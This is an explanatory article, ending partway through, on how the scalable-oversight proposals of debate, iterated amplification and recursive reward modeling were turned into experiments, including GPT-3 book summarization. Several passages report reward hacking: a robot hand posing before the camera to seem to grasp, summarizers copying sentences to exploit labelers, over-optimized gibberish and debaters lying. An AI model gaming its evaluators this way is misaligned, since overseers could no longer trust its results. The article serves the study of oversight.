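# How debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling were turned into language-model experiments

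## The three proposals and what each one assumed

Scalable oversight is the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Three proposals from 2018 shaped much of the field. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of that model, and the process repeats with the improved model. In recursive reward modeling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate and train a model on a harder task. Debate and amplification came from OpenAI, and recursive reward modeling came mainly from DeepMind. The researchers described all three for AI agents in general, and their limited tests used handwritten digits and small algorithmic puzzles. In 2021, researchers began rebuilding the proposals with language models, starting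 with summaries of whole books.

### Training needs a judgment

To improve, a machine-learning system needs a training signal, meaning a measure of which outputs are good. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go. A person can supply it for labeling a photograph or driving, either by doing the task or by judging how the system did. But some tasks are too big for a person to judge reliably, such as designing a city's transit system or overseeing everything that happens on a large computer network. Waiting for the results is possible in principle, but a transit plan might take ten years to show them. Developers could instead reward something easy to measure that usually goes along with the real goal, such as user ratings, but a system trained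 hard on ratings may learn to manipulate the users who give them.

All three proposals extend a method for tasks of the middle kind, where people can recognize good work even if they cannot do it themselves or write down a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and Atari players. The policy, the model the researchers ultimately want to train, produces the answers or actions. The reward model learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is. A person watches two one- or two-second clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better one, and the reward model is adjusted to predict such choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the predicted reward. The person keeps comparing new clips while this training continues.

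The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the choices to the scores. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

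The approach is attractive because it needs little human effort. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, and the reward model scored the rest of the policy's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

The same post describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the judge or the reward model instead of doing the task well. The researchers were able to fix the problem because they noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. On a task that nobody can check, faked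 success would earn the same reward as real success. The three 2018 proposals try to give the evaluator better help with such tasks.

### Debate

In Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the help comes from an opponent. A person may overlook a subtle flaw in an answer but recognize it once another system points it out. The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
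2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go. The argument is mainly for training. Afterwards, a user can take a debater's initial answer and skip the argument.

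Debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hoped, the game would have honest equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and in an honest one, both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting, since it could well be true for arithmetic and false for ethics.

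"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about the best place for a vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, and the debate ends when one debater has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, rather than listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If both debate well, the line they follow is evidence about the whole tree. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has conceded that Alaska was a bad answer and should lose.

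Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an error-free program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution and H only has to check it, the two together can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. Training from ordinary human judgments corresponds to this second case.

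Debate adds an opponent. Alice proposes x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if there is some x that H accepts whatever y Bob replies with, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, for a suitable choice of judge. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

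Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge does not know the right count and can only add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They then repeat this with that half.

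| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her two halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge. Had she said 6 and split it correctly, every half would have been true and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge. The judge's work also grows very slowly, since sixteen numbers take four halvings and about a million take twenty.

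The example is simpler than real questions because Bob always knows which half is false, the judge never makes a mistake, and the dispute always ends in a fact the judge can check. The theorem itself assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues called the whole thing an analogy. Later work on obfuscated arguments, in which even an honest debater cannot find the false step, challenged the assumption that Bob always knows which half is false and led to new theorems.

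#### The test on handwritten digits

The paper's experiment was much more limited than its theory. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a small image classifier to name a digit from only six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a version that saw four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. This classifier served as the judge. The two debaters saw the whole image. Each committed to a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher at the end won.

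The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This was a strict test, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on every image and needed only one to work. Without the commitment at the start, the liar could change its story during the game and win with any wrong guess by the judge, and the honest win rates fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the intuition that an image is likely to contain more pixels that show the truth convincingly than pixels that show a lie convincingly. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. A debater would naturally prove that a digit is not an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow that. How often the honest debater won therefore depended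 partly on what kinds of evidence the rules allowed.

The experiment left out much of the proposal it was testing. The judge was a fixed classifier, trained beforehand on labeled digits. The debaters, one of which was required to lie, were not trained. They chose each move by tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which is closer to perfect play than a training run would be likely to get.

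Because so many later experiments assigned debaters their sides, it is easy to miss that the game as proposed lets them choose what to argue for, and that both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues counted this as a reason for optimism, since neither player has to lie to the human. They assigned sides in their experiment because it makes honesty easy to measure. If the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would choose it. The inference is sound, but it depends on training reaching optimal play. It also doesn't cover the 11.1% of six-pixel games that the liar won, where a debater free to choose might have found that lying was a winning strategy.

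Irving and colleagues also openly substituted an information gap for a capability gap. Debate is meant to supervise systems that reason better than the judge, but hardly any existed in 2018, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the judge is less able to make sense of it. The judge can take a pixel that a debater reveals at face value, but may not understand a step in a difficult argument even when it is in plain view.

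Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in ordinary language about which it was, before a human judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal only one pixel during the debate. Lying was very hard, because a false claim about one part of the photograph had to be consistent with everything around it. These were informal games among people who knew the rules well, and the paper reports no win rates.

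The paper raised two worries that matter for later attempts to train debaters. Training might go in circles if both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, which lets one of them start lying and win for a while. People may also be poor judges, especially when a false statement agrees with what they already believe. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to replace the person in most debates. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that the scheme assumes judging is easier than debating. If a model judge had to reach human level before anyone could train a debater, researchers would first need to solve the alignment problem for the judge. Irving called this unresolved.

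### Iterated amplification

Amplification is the older idea, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand it. Amplification provides help through delegation and depends on decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers help to do or judge the whole.

Amplification starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H gets a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and passes it to X. After seeing X's answer, H may ask another, and after a few of these H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues called this combination of a person and several calls to the model Amplify(H, X). Because a person's time is scarce, a second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. H′ and X can then answer many questions without H. Finally, in a step called distillation,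 X trains on the questions and finished answers, and learns to give directly the answers that took the combined system several steps. The improved X then becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats.

At first X's answers are noise, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and with its help H can answer slightly harder ones. X then learns to answer these too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the result is a single model that approximates an enormous team of copies of H. X need not work the way such a team would, because the decomposition is only used for training and X can find shortcuts.

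AlphaZero improves through a similar loop, in which a search improves on the network's moves and the network learns to imitate the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and amplification has no such external reward. How H splits up questions and combines the results implicitly determines what counts as a good answer, on matters of both fact and value. This makes amplification attractive for tasks like evaluating a transit plan, where no scoring rule exists. However, if H splits up the question poorly, no final score will reveal it.

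#### Five puzzles and a scripted expert

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model is given a rule that shuffles 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after the rule has been applied many times. The decomposition halves the number of shuffles at each step, so finding where an item lands after six shuffles means first finding where it lands after three, and then where an item in that position lands after three more. This continues down to single shuffles, which are looked up in the rule and always answered correctly. The other tasks were computing a variable defined through a chain of other variables, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and identifying which tree in a forest contains a given point.

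A short hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and supplied the correct decomposition each time. OpenAI's 2018 post about the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, explains that the researchers put off using a real person as the training signal because it would have introduced complications.

Amplification was compared with ordinary training on correct final answers. It learned all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that played H. These are different units, and X still trained on a large amount of data, which H′ and X generated together. But amplification required less from the expert, which is probably the right thing to count for a method intended to use human experts.

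The results also give some indication of how errors pass from one level to the next. On the shuffling task, X was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level shallower, because a deeper answer needs several correct subanswers. The losses were small in this task, where the decomposition and the lookups at the lowest level were perfect.

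Christiano and colleagues acknowledged their simplifications, writing that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks." All five tasks have known solutions, which makes them easy to study but quite unlike the tasks the method is for. X learned by copying answers, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would require learning a reward model from Amplify(H, X) and then applying reinforcement learning. They also had a ready-made set of questions that included every subquestion H would ask, whereas for a realistic task someone would have to construct that set.

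For real tasks, the key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy working alone. In the transit example, copies of X could separately estimate building costs, predict who will ride which routes and look for risks, and the person would weigh their reports. Dividing the work this way may be very inefficient, but Christiano and colleagues argued that this is fine because a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one still gives X something to learn from.

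A person using amplification may not think of the right subquestions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example of evaluators discussing a job applicant whose name suggests a particular race. None of them means to discriminate, but they never ask whether the name is influencing them. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to raise that question. This is the main practical difference between the two methods. In theory, they can handle much the same range of problems, because debate matches the definition of PSPACE by adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification matches an equivalent definition by recursion of polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues also pointed out that the two could blend, for example by training the model that writes subquestions to look for inconsistencies in the answers.

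### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) kept the 2017 method almost unchanged but gave the human evaluator help from previously trained agents. Agent A(1) trains on ordinary human feedback. After that, each agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate the work of the next agent, A(k). The help might be a summary of a large amount of data, background information, or the solution to a smaller problem that the user has split off. A reward model learns from the user's assisted judgments, and A(k) trains against that reward model.

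Leike and colleagues' main example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Feedback is very slow, because the user would have to read an entire novel to give a single judgment. Assistants therefore help the user evaluate the novel by summarizing the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing how well the prose flows. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could do it, so the assistants can themselves train on human feedback. The assistants and the author have different tasks, unlike in the basic version of amplification, where the same model answers both the question and the subquestions. Leike and colleagues still classed their proposal as a form of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation.

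"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" states two assumptions: that a model can learn what users intend to a sufficiently high accuracy, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The second assumption has an exception. When the answer is just yes or no, checking it can be as hard as finding it, unless the user also demands an explanation. This exception matters because many later experiments used questions with only two possible answers.

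Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning allows a policy to find solutions that its evaluators would never have thought of, whereas a perfect imitator can only be as good as whatever it imitates. But the policy can also exploit errors in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduced an example from earlier work on Atari games, in which researchers stopped updating a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues thought this kind of exploitation might be the greatest weakness of reward modeling. Fresh human feedback during training can help if the person can see what has gone wrong, which on hard tasks again depends on the assistants.

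The assistants' work must also cover everything that matters. If nobody evaluates the novel's ending, the author agent can write any ending. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could criticize the proposal for omissions.

The paper leaves open whether errors accumulate. A small blind spot in A(1) might distort the training of A(2), whose mistakes then distort A(3). Training might instead reduce the errors, for example if several assistants check one another. If one could show that errors stay within bounds, the case for trusting the whole chain would resemble a proof by induction, in which each agent inherits its good behavior from the one before. The paper contains no experiment of its own on this question. Its data came from earlier studies of reward modeling in Atari games, in which no trained assistants helped with the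 feedback.

### Why all three needed language

The experiments used pixels and shuffled lists as stand-ins for tasks in natural language. A debater has to make a point that a person can follow, a helper in amplification has to understand a subquestion that someone has just thought up, and an assistant evaluator in recursive reward modeling has to explain what is wrong with a story's plot. Irving called natural language the most important domain for debate because people use it to discuss abstract concepts and subtle moral ones, and said the debate experiments had used images only because images were easier.

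The language models of the time were not good enough for experiments in natural language. Irving and colleagues wrote that "unrestricted dialog models remain far from human performance," and OpenAI told general readers that "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task." Christiano and colleagues noted that imitating H on a realistic task might require "a high-quality language model." Their own model used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols and sentences of two to eight symbols. Leike and colleagues saw language as a more efficient way for humans to give feedback and a possible way to make an agent's internal workings readable. Their leading example was an all-text task.

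Irving described two ways forward in 2019. People could play the debaters, so that researchers could study the judge without waiting for better models, or models could hold very short debates, perhaps an answer followed by a single objection that points to the problematic part. Better language models would eventually make the full versions possible to try. But a language model can also argue, criticize or split up a question when asked, without any training for that role. Researchers could therefore run something that looked like debate or amplification without the training loop that was central to both proposals.

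Six assumptions run through the 2018 papers, and the later experiments are easier to compare with these in view:

1. **An able judge.** With the right help, a person, or a model standing in for one, reaches sound verdicts on work that would otherwise be too hard to judge. All three proposals need this. The 2018 experiments had no human judges apart from the informal cat-and-dog games.

2. **Free choice of position.** Debaters pick the answer they defend and may agree with each other. This belongs to debate alone. An experiment with an assigned side, meaning a position that the experimenter tells a debater to defend whether or not it is true, can measure whether truth has an advantage but cannot show which side a debater would have chosen.

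3. **Training to equilibrium.** Debate promises honesty only at or near optimal play, so training has to get there and remain stable. An inference-only experiment, in which models play their roles from a prompt and do not train by the game, leaves this untested.

4. **Decomposability.** Hard questions break into parts that are easier to answer or to check, and the parts cover everything important. In amplification, a person has to find the parts. In recursive reward modeling, people divide up the evaluation, perhaps with help from agents, and in debate the opponent looks for the weak part.

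5. **Repeated rounds.** Amplification and recursive reward modeling gain their power by feeding each improved model back in as the next helper, so errors must not grow faster than ability. A single round of assistance can show that the help is useful but cannot show what happens after ten. In debate, the rounds that matter are the exchanges within a game, and a single objection reaches much less far than a long series of replies.

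6. **No external reward.** On the tasks these methods are for, there is no answer key, and the training signal has to come from the assisted judgment itself. Experimenters need known answers to measure their results. The test of the assumption is whether those answers stay out of the training.

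## Summarizing whole books with GPT-3

Until 2018, researchers had mostly applied training from human judgments to simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI spent the next two years getting it to work on text. In 2021, a team there combined this training with decomposition to teach GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to summarize entire novels. The labelers, the paid workers whose judgments guided the training, did not have to read the novels.

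### Learning from comparisons of text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, began with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. A labeler saw a piece of text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best one. The rest of the training followed the 2017 method, with one addition. A policy that pursues reward alone can end up producing gibberish that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

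R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the text, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The trained policy gives the summary probability π, and the original model gives it probability ρ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, a summary that training has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

About 5,000 human choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarization took 60,000 choices, and the results were worse. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. The researchers read the same summaries and disagreed with the labelers. They had told the labelers to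 penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. OpenAI described the labelers' shortcut in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) as "if the summary copies, then select it." The models had exploited a flaw in the labelers' judgment. The researchers caught it because a news article takes only a few minutes to read, so they could judge the summaries themselves.

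Ziegler and colleagues presented their experiments as a step toward all three proposals, though they doubted that the language models of 2019 were ready for the full methods. Christiano, Irving and Amodei, who wrote the debate paper, were among the paper's eight authors.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the next project, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, dealt with the labeling problem. The team moved to larger models in the style of GPT-3 and collected comparisons in big batches, which left time to check their quality. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors received training, a shared chat room and individual video calls. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They preferred the best model's summaries of Reddit posts to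 the posters' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how summaries changed as they optimized more strongly against the reward model. A little optimization improved the summaries, but much more made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences. One over-optimized summary, of a post by a man wondering whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby."

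This paper is less closely linked to the 2018 proposals. Its future work section cites the amplification paper for the idea of training systems that help people evaluate, but does not mention debate. Its main contribution was a working method, which the book project reused almost in full.

### A tree of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, chose a task that is expensive for people to judge. Christiano and Leike, who had led the amplification and recursive reward modeling papers, managed the team. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. Direct feedback on whole books would therefore have cost more than 50 times as much per data point as feedback on the pieces. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 labels, the team could have gathered summaries of at most 2,000 books.

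GPT-3 could not have read the books in one go either. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, held 2,048 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is a few pages. The team's solution to both problems was a tree:

1. A fixed program cuts the book into sections of about 600 tokens, preferably at paragraph or chapter breaks.
2. The model summarizes each section in at most 128 tokens. These tasks are the leaves of the tree, at height 0.
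3. The program joins 10 to 13 consecutive leaf summaries, and the model summarizes the result in at most 192 tokens. This is height 1.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries for the model to summarize again, and continues until one summary is left. Most books reach height 3.

A typical book had about 200 leaves and 20 tasks at height 1. Each step was supposed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten, and by less at the top. The table follows a hypothetical novel of 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, with summary lengths chosen to fit those limits.

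| Height | Summaries written | Input to each | Length of each | Combined length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 600 tokens of the novel | 100 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| 1 | 20 | 10 summaries, 1,000 tokens | 150 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, about 1,000 tokens | 180 tokens | 540 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, 540 tokens | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |

A section from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit. At a leaf, the section takes up 600 tokens and the program reserves 128 for the answer, which leaves about 1,300 tokens, enough for 13 earlier summaries. At section 150, the model therefore has summaries of the previous 13 sections and no information from the 136 before those. At height 1, only about five earlier summaries fit, but each covers ten sections, so together they reach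 further back in less detail.

Shorter works need fewer levels of summary. In OpenAI's online demonstration, *Romeo and Juliet* went from 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to seven totaling 692, and finally to one of 116 words, according to Dynamically Typed's newsletter item *OpenAI Summarizing Books*.

### Feedback on one summary at a time

Labelers first wrote summaries for sample tasks from the tree, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to improve the summarization model through reinforcement learning, with the same kind of penalty as before, then repeated the process with the improved summarization model. Because every task in the tree has the same form, one model could learn them all.

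Labelers got help on tasks above the leaves, where an existing model first wrote the summaries that served as input. In the example above, a labeler at height 1 could judge a summary covering 6,000 tokens of the novel by reading 1,000 tokens. At height 2, the same amount of reading covered about 40,000 tokens. A longer book therefore adds tasks without making any single task much longer.

Labelers judged summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also favored summaries that described larger developments instead of listing events. They took each summary's length into account, because otherwise the model might have learned to write the longest summary allowed.

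Wu and colleagues rewarded the model for each summary separately. If a leaf summary omitted a clue to the ending and the final summary later failed to make sense, that failure did not reduce the leaf summary's reward. They introduced the tasks gradually, training first on the opening sections of each book, then on the first subtree (the first task at height 1 and the leaves below it), and finally on the full tree. They had no formal rule for when to move to the next stage and did so when the summaries looked good enough.

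The team also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, which is the main difference between the basic version of amplification and recursive reward modeling. On leaf tasks, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. The comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries. Christiano and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that many important uses of amplification would need a reward model, and this result supports that view, at least for short passages.

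### The test on forty new books

For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. GPT-3's training data did not include them. A side experiment showed that this precaution was necessary. When the team asked the original GPT-3 questions from a standard test about older books and films, it matched or beat the best published systems on nearly every measure without seeing any summary, evidently because it had learned about these works during training.

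Two labelers read each new book and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5, and over 5% scored 6, which is similar to the average human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). The model's average score was well below the human average. At the largest model size, reinforcement learning clearly outperformed imitation alone.

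Most of the weak summaries read like lists of events. The models confused characters and gave too much space to the early chapters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. All six nonfiction books in the set ranked among the top eleven for summary quality, which suggests that the models struggled partly with following a story.

More surprisingly, a model trained only on the first subtree of each book did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues considered several explanations. One was that the model may have had too little practice on leaves, which made up only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning but make up nearly 90% of a typical tree. This is unlikely, because the last model was worse at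 every height, including the upper ones it had practiced more. The team could not rule out a bug or bad luck in the training run.

Feedback on the opening of a book carried over to the rest, which reduced the human labor needed. But this also makes the experiment a weaker test of scalable oversight. Labelers relied most on the model's help at heights 2 and 3, where their feedback brought no measurable improvement, so the evidence that assisted feedback can train a model comes mainly from the first level above the leaves.

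### How much of amplification and reward modeling remained

Wu and colleagues described their method as iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, trained from the lowest-level tasks up. They said it also counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher-level ones. The experiment went well beyond the 2018 test of amplification, in which a short program played the human on puzzles with known solutions, because people gave the feedback and training used no answer key. OpenAI called it the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

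In amplification, however, the person thinks of the subquestions. The general scheme in the 2021 paper lets a model do this too, by either requesting the answer to a simpler task or responding with what it has. For a report on climate policy, it might first request a list of promising measures and then an estimate of how effective reducing food waste would be. In the book experiment, a program made all such decisions by counting tokens, and the model learned only to respond. The experiment therefore could not show whether people or models can find good ways to divide a task. The model also had no way to request missing information, such as who a newly mentioned character was.

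The team also left out distillation, which here would have meant training one model to read a book and write its summary in a single pass. Wu and colleagues noted that this would require a very large context window. It would also have saved little computation, because the leaf tasks use most of it. Without distillation, the model got better at summarizing a page or two but never learned to do a whole subtree's work alone. Improved models did help to produce the inputs for later training, so the team kept part of the loop.

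The book experiment also departed from recursive reward modeling, though less obviously. In Leike and colleagues' example, assistants help a user judge a fantasy novel itself, whereas labelers in the book experiment judged each summary only against its direct input. Above the leaves of the tree, that input consisted of other summaries, so the model's earlier output both helped the labelers and served as their standard of correctness. At the top, the reward measured how well the final text summarized the summaries below it, whether or not those were true to the book.

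This can miss errors, as a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* shows. Someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model received a section that left this unclear, and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage." A labeler who sees only the same section might accept that reading. The labeler at the next level sees only the summary, and has to count a marriage proposal as accurate. Under these rules, a better summary that mentioned a dance would contradict its input.

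Wu and colleagues recognized the problem and wrote that, ideally, the labeler and the model would both summarize the original stretch of the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and consulting the text when something looked wrong. The limited context window was an obstacle. The change would also have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder, so the team began with the simpler version.

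### How errors build up

Mistakes can enter at every level, and the levels above cannot correct them. If each step distorted 5% of the claims that passed through it, about 19% of the surviving claims would be wrong after the four steps of a typical tree. The real rates are unknown, but the ratings fit this pattern. Labelers scored the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries from any single level, where they had judged each summary only against the text it summarized.

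A distorted claim can also become more prominent as the text around it gets shorter. In OpenAI's demonstration, the final 116-word summary of *Romeo and Juliet* changes the play's ending by having Romeo buy poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he buys it for himself, and tells the poison to go with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." A model that saw this line without the rest of the plot could easily misread it.

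Omissions build up similarly. A mystery may depend on a detail that seems trivial in chapter 2, and a growing resentment may show only in small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary can therefore miss the main theme even if every step was reasonable. Wu and colleagues thought a learned decomposition might help with some of these cases but perhaps not all, because the method assumes parts of a task can be done separately.

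The buildup affects the training as well as the summaries. Labelers agreed with one another less when the input summaries were incoherent, so the feedback became noisier higher in the tree. The inputs also changed after every round of training. A model trained at height 1 on leaf summaries from an older version would then have to combine its own, which differed from the ones it had practiced on. This effect is strongest near the top of the tree and late in a book, where the most earlier outputs feed into the task. The team did not measure the size of the effect, but they found that further training on the leaves usually led to better-rated summaries at height 1, so in those cases the benefit of better inputs outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones.

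Leike and colleagues had asked whether a chain of assistants would multiply errors or correct them. In this design, no level could correct the one below it, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a chain corrects errors. The design did make errors easier to find afterwards, because a person who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the tree to the passage it came from.

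### When the book fits in the window

Leading models no longer need a tree of summaries to read a novel. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) cites a reported capacity of up to 2 million tokens for Google's Gemini, enough for about 16 novels of the length used in the table. It adds that most models still struggled with very long inputs. Researchers therefore still use summaries of summaries, but they usually prompt an already trained model for each step instead of training one on labelers' feedback. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for testing book summarizers, includes this method for books that exceed a model's context window, splitting them into sections of, for example, 2,048 tokens.

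Ou and Lapata also tested a remedy similar to the one the 2021 team had put off. At each merge, they gave the model relevant passages from the source, either alongside the lower summaries or in place of them. They used Llama 3.1 models, which have a 128,000-token window, on 194 books and 151 sets of court documents. The best version with source passages beat both the plain tree and a one-pass summary on nearly every measure. The one-pass method was at a disadvantage because the average document was longer than the window and the researchers had to cut off the excess. Some of the automatic measures also favor text that stays close to the source. Even so, the results suggest that access to the source offsets some of the quality lost through repeated merging.

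Longer context windows have removed one of the two reasons for splitting up books, and they make the missing distillation step much more practical. The other reason was the time people need to judge a summary. Without a model's help, a labeler still has to read for about 12 hours to check a one-pass summary against the book.

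## Splitting questions into parts that models answer separately

Dividing the books required no judgment about where to cut, but amplification depends on finding a good split for each new question. It also depends on helpers who can answer their parts well while knowing little about the rest. In 2018 Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research nonprofit, presented this idea as the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that tasks break down into small and mostly independent subtasks.

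What each helper sees determines how demanding the hypothesis is. In the 2018 algorithmic puzzles, the model answering a subquestion could consult every fact in the puzzle but did not know the original question. The script that stood in for the person knew the question and the answers so far, but never saw all the facts. Christiano and colleagues hoped this arrangement would let people supervise work on material too long to read, such as a hundred-page design document. A person could ask what the design's largest risks are, and keep dividing that question until each piece concerned only a few isolated facts.

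### Experiments with people

Ought first tested splitting questions into parts on people. Owain Evans, who posted the results on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to test whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. People were a sensible substitute because a language model of the time might have failed simply by misreading the question.

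In relay programming, people took turns on the same math problem, each continuing from the previous person's work. This limits how long each person thinks, but it doesn't split the problem into separate parts.

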